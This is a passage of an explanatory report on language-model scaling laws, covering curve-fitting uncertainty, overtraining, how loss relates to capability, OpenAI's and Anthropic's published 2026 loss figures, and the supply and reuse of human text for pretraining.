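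The number of non-embedding parameters in a model, N, is proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. If developers increase layers and width in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss that falls as 1/width falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the fitted exponent of 0.348 in the Chinchilla formula. The match is encouraging, but many theories could produce an exponent near one third, and this one does not explain how loss falls with data.

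Another explanation is based on how often text calls for different skills. In theoretical work cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, Eric Michaud and others suggest that a model learns separate skills roughly in order of that frequency. Text calls for a few skills constantly but most only rarely. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss from skills the model has not yet learned. On this view, returns diminish because each new skill helps with less of the text, although a rare skill may still be valuable to the people who need it.

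### How small errors grow when the curve is extended

Small errors in the constants become serious when developers extend the curve to runs far larger than the ones they have measured. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of the DeepMind experiments, the 2022 and 2024 constants give nearly identical losses of 2.295 and 2.306, but at 10^26 FLOP they give 1.795 and 1.880. According to the corrected 2024 constants, a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.88. The 2022 constants put the requirement at only about 2 × 10^24, roughly fifty times less. The worked example above has the same weakness, since 10^26 FLOP is tens of thousands of times more compute than most of the runs used to fit the curve.

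Even when a program fits the data well, other constants may fit about as well and give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest measured compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, as the standard method's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, even two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

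This happens because the constants can compensate for one another. A curve with a high floor and a steep descent can look much like one with a low floor and a gentle descent when the measurements cover only the early part. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all the good fits. Their method divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes where that error is too large for a good fit.

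Fitting a scaling law also requires test models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formulas to runs with a single ratio and tested them on other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, and the 2020 formula explained 50%.

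A better formula sometimes improves predictions. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one reduced set of runs, its error at the farthest scales was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but on the full set the two were almost equal. Outsiders often can't check such fits, because most papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found in a survey of over 50 papers on scaling. A company that tests its predictions against each new large model has a safer basis for planning than anyone who extends a published curve.

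### Why developers overtrain

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but running the model also takes compute, and a smaller model uses less per token. Developers therefore often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run.

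The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. The model in the table with a budget of 10^24 FLOP has 96 billion parameters. A model half that size can match its loss if it trains on 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion. This takes 26% more training compute but halves the compute needed for each answer, so the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.7 trillion tokens after training. A model a quarter of the size needs 4.5 times the original training compute. Below about 14 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the formula's term for model size alone would exceed the larger model's whole reducible loss.

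Reinforcement learning makes small models even more attractive, because the model writes many practice attempts before any customer uses it, and every token takes compute. If the model trained on every token it wrote, which takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, the half-size model would save enough compute to offset its extra pretraining after about 0.7 trillion tokens. The saving grows with the length of the attempts, so a company that plans a lot of reinforcement learning has good reason to choose a smaller model from the start.

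Nesov's estimate of 60 tokens per active parameter for the Claude Opus 4 models would be about three times the Chinchilla ratio. The comparison is rough because the DeepMind experiments used models that use every parameter for every token. Overtraining uses up text faster, so a developer who overtrains a model to save on running costs may run out of data sooner.

### From lower loss to better performance

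Developers want lower loss mainly because it should make a model more capable, but a small drop in loss can produce a large gain in ability on a task, or none. Suppose a proof needs 100 tokens in a row to be right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it completes the proof 37% of the time. Raising that probability to 99.5% lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.005 nats per token, but raises the success rate to 61%. The model's overall loss can also fall because it has become better at predicting addresses or sports results, which has no effect on the proof.

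Multiple-choice tests add another complication because a model gets a question right only when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how probabilities are turned into scores across five model families and twelve benchmarks. If the correct option rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong one rises from 12% to 25%, the model still fails the question. A much smaller change can turn a wrong answer into a right one if the two options were nearly level.

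On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that models gave the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% for a measure that compared this probability with those of the wrong options. Accuracy tracked compute even less closely. Predicting a score therefore requires knowing how scale changes the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

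More recent work has had better results. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and found that loss on MMLU questions predicts accuracy along an S-shaped curve. The same fall in loss brings a large gain in accuracy in the steep middle of the curve and almost none at either end. They had to choose the question format carefully. In the usual format, where the model answers with a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer, compute explained 61%, and accuracy barely fell.

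They also found that loss fell unevenly across subjects. On one set of training data, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss on science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The loss on humanities questions started much higher, at 3.16, but fell to about 1.61. Two models with similar average losses could therefore have quite different strengths if they were trained on different text.

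Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. Their formula is −ln Q = K/C^k, where Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, C is compute, and K and k are constants fitted to each benchmark. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halved −ln Q. Starting from 6%, Q would rise to 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%. The same formula thus produces gains that first grow and then shrink.

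They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version with separate terms for size and data also worked for overtrained models with up to 160 tokens per parameter. These predictions are good, and more accurate than those made by fitting loss to compute and then accuracy to loss, where the errors of the two steps add up. But a planned frontier run may be hundreds of times larger than the test runs used to plan it. The team also left out results less than five points above guessing because they were too noisy, so the method has almost no data to fit for a task that every small model fails.

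## Whether pretraining stalled after GPT-4

In late 2024, several news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing the gains that the scaling laws predicted. Outsiders could not check this for two years because the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in November and December 2026.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

Most of the reports were about Orion, which OpenAI was preparing as its next large release. Bloomberg wrote in November 2024 that Orion had done poorly on programming questions unlike those in its training data. People at the company considered it a smaller step beyond existing models than GPT-4 had been beyond GPT-3.5. According to the same article, Google's next Gemini model had performed less well than the company hoped. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late, and had improved on its predecessor less than the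 company expected given its size and cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the best public test of pretraining scale in those years because it was a much larger model without o1's reasoning training. Gwern estimated that each full generation used about a hundred times the compute of the last, so half a generation would mean about ten times. At launch, OpenAI reported scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, of 9% for GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-4.5 and 87% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Scale had helped a great deal, but reasoning training had helped more, and the reasoning model cost customers far less. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 15 times as much per output token. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its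 API that July.

None of this showed whether GPT-4.5 had missed its forecast loss, which was the standard OpenAI's researchers used. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, the researchers had moved away from public benchmarks because models were trained on so much of the internet that their training data often included the test questions or close variants. They instead measured loss on text kept out of training, such as OpenAI's monorepo, the single repository for the company's code.

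### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published losses of this kind for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to one that OpenAI had not released, as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The test text is a fixed collection from OpenAI's codebase. The table gives the losses for six of the models.

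| Model | Release | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.028 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 0.115 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | 0.029 |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the true next token an average probability of e^(−0.91), or 40% (again a geometric mean). For Astra the figure is e^(−0.761), or 47%. The difference compounds over successive tokens. If both models split the code into the same tokens, Astra gives a typical stretch of 100 tokens about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

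The figures support part of what Bloomberg was told in 2024. GPT-4o's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5's was 0.034 lower, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz, who went through all the data points, including models missing from the table, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This fits Lorica's (2026) observation in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

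Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026, but by GPT-5.5 it had only returned to about the level GPT-4.5 had reached roughly a year earlier. The large improvement over GPT-4.5 came between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December, Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss figures. Claude 1, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313. Three successive models in the mid-sized Sonnet line all had 0.279, Claude Fable 5.2 had 0.237, and an internal model had 0.225.

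Three separate pretraining runs would be unlikely to produce figures that agree to three decimal places, so the Sonnet models probably share a base model that Anthropic improved through post-training. If so, the flat stretch reflects a decision not to pretrain a new model for each release, and is not evidence that a new one would have been no better.

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the figures are not directly comparable because the companies used different test text and different tokens. The same model can have a far lower loss on repetitive program code than on an essay. The unit of measurement can also make a large difference. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.91 per token equals 0.23 per character, which happens to be close to Anthropic's latest figures.

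From the first model in each series to the internal one, loss fell by 26% at OpenAI and 28% at Anthropic. Using percentages removes differences of unit, but not differences in the test text. If more of one company's text is inherently unpredictable, the same improvement in a model will produce a smaller percentage fall there. The useful similarity is that both series have a flat stretch followed by a clear fall, although the companies measured different models on different data.

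### How sharp the change in 2026 was

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted OpenAI's losses, leaving out the internal model, with two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the true token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

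The ratio of seven depends a good deal on how one draws the lines. The early line averages the steep drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long flat stretch that followed. That first step lowered loss by 0.08, more than the total of about 0.07 implied by a rate of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to the break. A line starting at GPT-4 would probably be flatter and make the later change look even larger. Counting only the models that set new records makes the change look smaller. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is three times METR's earlier rate instead of seven. The later line also covers only nine months of releases. Loss almost certainly fell faster in 2026, but its long-run pace could be well below the later line's 0.156 a year.

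Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on its cause. OpenAI may have put more compute into each run, found better training methods, chosen better text or used AI systems to speed up the research. Or it may have had trouble with pretraining and then fixed it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, argues that this last explanation should be the default and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break.

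On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used compute it previously couldn't use well. gw estimates that Spud and Astra were five or six months apart. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for another scale-up, possibly overlapping with the first.

The losses fit this account, because a company that falls behind its trend and then catches up will produce a flat stretch and then a steep drop even if the underlying rate of progress never changes. From GPT-4 to Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, which also points to catching up. gw does not claim to have proved the account, which doesn't rule out help from AI. But catching up ends once a company has used its backlog of ideas and compute, so if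 loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, gw's account would look much weaker. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

### Capability scores followed a different path

METR found that capability scores did not speed up as much as the fall in loss. Epoch AI's figures for the start of the period are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on the ECI in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 twelve weeks later. That rate of about 15 points a year is close to the average of 14 since late 2024, whereas a sevenfold acceleration would have meant about 100. However, the comparison ends in March, before the largest falls in loss, and each score has a margin of error of two or three points.

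The main acceleration in scores came earlier, in April 2024, when the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nearly doubled. Epoch AI associates this with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat at the time.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates the scores by company. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of one. Anthropic's scores roughly doubled their pace in late 2025, about a year later, and the writer asks whether this was simply the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late. Some people had attributed it to coding agents speeding up AI research. Nobody had offered that explanation for the 2024 acceleration, because agents were then too weak. The data are sparse, and two similar bends can have different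 causes. But OpenAI's scores clearly sped up well over a year before its loss did.

The finished models therefore improved even though loss stayed flat. A base model's loss cannot reflect later reinforcement learning, and a reasoning model's chain of thought does not lower that loss either, according to Pachocki's post as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

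It is just as hard to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but that link became visible only afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

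Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from cl100k to o200k. The names refer to their vocabularies of roughly 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary has room for longer tokens, which raise the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokens hold 5% more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 in the old tokens, and the improvement on GPT-4 would be 0.049, not 0.006. Much of the apparent stall in 2023 and 2024 would then disappear.

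The conclusion about GPT-4.5 is even more sensitive to the assumptions. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. If GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each used ten times the compute of the model before it, GPT-4's 0.08 drop in loss should have been followed by a drop of 0.053 for GPT-4.5. The published drop is 0.034, but the gap disappears if the new tokens contain just 2% more code than the old ones. The constants also come from other models and other text, so we can't tell from the published losses whether GPT-4.5 did worse than its scaling law predicts.

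The tokenizer is a much weaker explanation for the lower loss in 2026. For a new tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761, its tokens would have to hold about 13% less code than GPT-4.5's. That would be a strange choice, since shorter tokens mean that the same text takes more compute to process.

OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. But all 13 models are tested on the same files, so if those files happen to be unusually hard, the differences between models change little. A bigger problem is that the set contains only code. Companies that sell coding agents have a strong reason to train on more code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things that still bring gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better, even if it gets no better at predicting history books or medical notes. Some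 of the fall in 2026 could therefore come from training on more code.

The age of the code could matter too. A model cannot easily predict calls to a software library released after its training data was collected. If the test files are recent, newer models have an advantage over GPT-4 that does not come from better learning. This advantage would appear suddenly when a company replaced an old base model with one trained on newer data, which could look like a break in the trend.

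Anthropic's losses are the best available check on these doubts. They also fall after a flat stretch, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's codebase or tokenizer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against causes that the companies share, such as selling coding agents and training on newer data over time. A stronger test would measure the old and new models' loss per character on several kinds of text, all written after the newest model's training data ends.

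### Time is not compute

OpenAI's chart arranges the models by date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so the chart would be a poor test of scaling laws even if loss were measured perfectly. Newer models usually use more compute, but not always. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to a September 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI, because it had turned to scaling post-training on a smaller model. Scaling laws don't predict that a smaller run will have a lower loss, so the flat losses of 2025 partly reflect OpenAI's choices about which models to build.

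OpenAI's pretraining did stall in a practical sense. For almost three years, apart from the expensive GPT-4.5, the company released no model that predicted its code much better than GPT-4 did. But pretraining had not reached a ceiling, because Astra's loss is 0.15 below GPT-4's and the internal model's is lower still.

The effect of a given amount of compute is much harder to work out. If GPT-4.5 did use ten times the compute of GPT-4, that increase lowered the loss by 0.034. If every tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, the further fall of 0.115 to Astra would take more than two thousand times the compute of GPT-4.5. Training compute for frontier models has tended to grow fivefold a year, which would be a factor of only about 17 in those 21 months. Something else would have to account for the remaining factor of more than a hundred.

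Better training methods could account for part of it. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this. More code in the training data could account for another part. Or the exchange rate could be wrong because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently, as gw's account suggests. If so, the next tenfold increase in compute may improve models more than GPT-4.5's disappointing launch implied. If better methods caused most of the fall in loss, that fall tells us little about the value of extra compute. Distinguishing between these explanations would require OpenAI to publish the training compute of each model, and preferably also the losses of small models trained with the old and new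 methods on the same data.

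## How much human text there is, and what repeating it adds

A pretraining run with ten times the compute needs about three times as much text if the developer keeps the best balance between model size and data. The supply of human text is finite, so it could run out before money or chips do. This possible limit is known as the data wall. How close it is depends on how much useful text exists and how many times a model can train on the same text and still improve.

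### Counting the web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They started from Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the index would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because they used a range for each input. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the index could contain from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

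They also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over all years, including text that search engines can't reach. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, menus or near-copies of other pages. Based on experiments with filters, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. For example, 20% of 510 trillion tokens is 102 trillion, and tripling that to account for repeated training gives 306 trillion. Their published "effective stock" is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Counted once, the usable text is about 50 to 200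 trillion tokens.

In an earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it again. The 2024 forecast is that a single training run will use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

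### How much text models already use

Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) lists how many tokens were used to train models whose parameters anyone can download. The table combines some of his figures with figures for two later models, taken from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and DeepSeek (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
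|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 710 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | 35 billion | 860 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 |

Training datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast. At that rate, they would have grown from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens to 90 trillion by mid-2026. But the largest total in Tramel's list is Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion, from April 2025, and many later models used less than 30 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their totals, and some of the published totals include repeated or machine-written text.

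Microsoft's count is easier to interpret, because the company used no machine-written text in pretraining and tried to remove any that its crawlers had picked up. According to passages quoted by Willison (2026), filtering cut Microsoft's own crawl from 1.2 trillion pages to 794 billion. The company kept another 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, about a tenth of that archive. At the average page length above, those 24.2 billion pages alone would hold about 42 trillion tokens, more than the whole pretraining run used, so a developer working at this scale still has more text than it needs.

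Overtraining uses up that margin quickly. For a fixed amount of compute, a model trained at k times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs √k times as many tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 per parameter, 41 trillion at five times that ratio and 183 trillion at a hundred times. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that human text would run out earlier, in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

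Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need even more text for the same compute. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took just under 10^25 FLOP. At Microsoft AI's ratio of 860 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 120 trillion tokens, which is within the estimated range for all the usable text on the indexed web. Only part of that ratio is overtraining, since Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal ratio for its design at 100 to 200. Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models implies far fewer tokens, about 27 trillion.

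### What repeated text is worth

An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. All the text is new to the model in the first epoch, but by later epochs it has already learned the common patterns, and more of what is left to learn is detail specific to that text. Memorising that detail lowers the loss on the training text but can raise it on new text, a problem called overfitting.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how fast repeated text loses its value. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

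D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R*, which Lyu (2026) gives as 15.39, determines how quickly the benefit of repetition declines. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 3.73 times U, so repeating the text is almost as useful as having four times as many unique tokens. With forty passes, R is 39 and D′ is only 15.2 times U. The table applies this to 30 trillion unique tokens and uses the corrected Chinchilla constants to estimate the part of the loss due to limited data.

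| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 0.024 |
| 4 | 120 trillion | 112 trillion | 0.015 |
| 16 | 480 trillion | 317 trillion | 0.010 |
| 40 | 1,200 trillion | 455 trillion | 0.009 |
| No limit | – | 492 trillion | 0.009 |

Going from four passes to forty takes ten times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.006. The advice to train for about four passes comes from this work, and developers follow it. *Loop the Loopies!*, for instance, describes two models, each trained for four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens.

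The formula is seriously flawed because it never predicts that more repetition will make a model worse. Real models do get worse, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. Repetition therefore does more harm when the model is larger or the dataset is smaller.

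This changes the advice on how to use compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured smaller models and more passes. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model reached 17.7. The comparison is convincing because Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, though at a tiny fraction of frontier scale.

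Training methods can also make repetition less harmful. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Their largest models needed over thirty times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately and averaged the predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimated that the standard recipe, even with a tuned number of passes, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined methods.

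Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. Their scaling laws predict that the saving in data will persist with larger datasets. Applying that prediction to 30 trillion tokens is a long extrapolation, since that is 150,000 times the data they started with. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about repetition at that scale. It shows in a simplified mathematical setting, with supporting tests on language models, that the number of nearly harmless passes over a dataset grows with its size.

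Repeating part of a dataset has different effects from repeating all of it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* finds that repeating a moderately sized subset many times harms a model more than repeating a large subset a few times or a small one many times. Developers can therefore reuse a small specialist collection many times. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that they can reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general text.

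### Strict filters or more text

Stricter filtering improves the text but leaves less of it, so developers must repeat it more. DCLM-Baseline, a popular open dataset, keeps about 1% of its source and contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Four passes over it would train a model about as well as 14 trillion fresh tokens, which is too few for a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering is worthwhile when compute is plentiful. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text, and trained models of different sizes for many passes on the original and on each filtered version. The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of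 the filtered versions.

Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters performed better than it did without them, unless there was eight times as much scrambled text as original text. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. False statements would be more harmful, but in a small check of Common Crawl, documents that supported the correct answers to exam questions outnumbered documents that contradicted those answers by at least ten to one.

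Filtering is still useful for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest estimated training run. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the true threshold could be very different. They tested only models that use every parameter for every token, and they did no post-training.

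Experiments with less compute often favour strict filters. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models learned more from repeated passes over a dense, high-quality subset than from fresh unfiltered text, even well beyond four epochs. In the Apple study, loosening the filter worked better than repeating the top 1% of text when that 1% held only 26 million tokens, but higher-quality text worked better when every version of the dataset was the same size. These results are compatible if the best filter depends on the compute available. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can take in nearly everything and separate what is useful from what is not. If so, the share of the web that counts as usable, currently 10% to 40%, will rise as models grow.

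### Private text, video and commissioned work

Private text is the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Doing so would also be a grave breach of privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points to business records, which AI companies increasingly reach through their customers. ChatGPT, for example, can connect to a company's Slack and Google Drive, although permission to consult those documents does not include permission to train on them.

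Video and images look plentiful, at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. These figures assume 30 tokens for each image or second of video, which makes the video about 12.5 billion hours long. Transcribing its speech would yield far fewer tokens. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 11,000 tokens, so if a tenth of the video were continuous speech, transcripts would add 14 trillion. Developers do train on images. Tramel's table shows that Kimi K2.5 was made by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. The number of tokens in a second of video is much clearer than how much that second teaches a model about language or reasoning.

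Paying people to write cannot replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If 10,000 specialists each wrote 1,000 words a day for 250 days, they would produce about 3 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of Microsoft's training text. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even this amount of expert writing could be useful. In further training on mathematics, their methods improved a model more with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

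Recordings of people using software are valuable for a similar reason. They show the false starts and corrections that rarely appear in a finished spreadsheet or program. At the video rate of 30 tokens a second, a million hours would come to about 108 billion tokens. That would add little to a general corpus, but it would be a lot of material on how people carry out tasks.

### Whether there is a data wall

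Runs at the published scale face no general shortage of tokens, but the next few steps up would be harder to supply. At Microsoft's ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 120 trillion tokens, which four passes over 30 trillion would nearly supply. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 380 trillion, and it would take more than twenty passes over the same text to be worth as much. Looser filters or a larger model trained on fewer tokens would help. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

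Useful tokens are already scarce in some fields. The 2025 Kimi K2 technical report describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited. Careful mathematics and records of long projects make up little of the web, and adding ordinary web pages can lower a model's average loss without teaching it much about either. Developers can try to fill these gaps with commissioned work or machine-written text.

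The evidence so far counts against a hard limit on pretraining from the supply of human text. The 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the text behind that drop was new, repeated or machine-written.

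## How synthetic data is made, what it adds and where it fails

A developer who runs short of useful human text can have a model generate more text. The model can rewrite existing documents, write new ones, or attempt a problem many times, with a program discarding the wrong answers. The leading laboratories use synthetic data widely, according to Patel and Han, though some developers avoid it. Microsoft AI, for example, kept it out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining.

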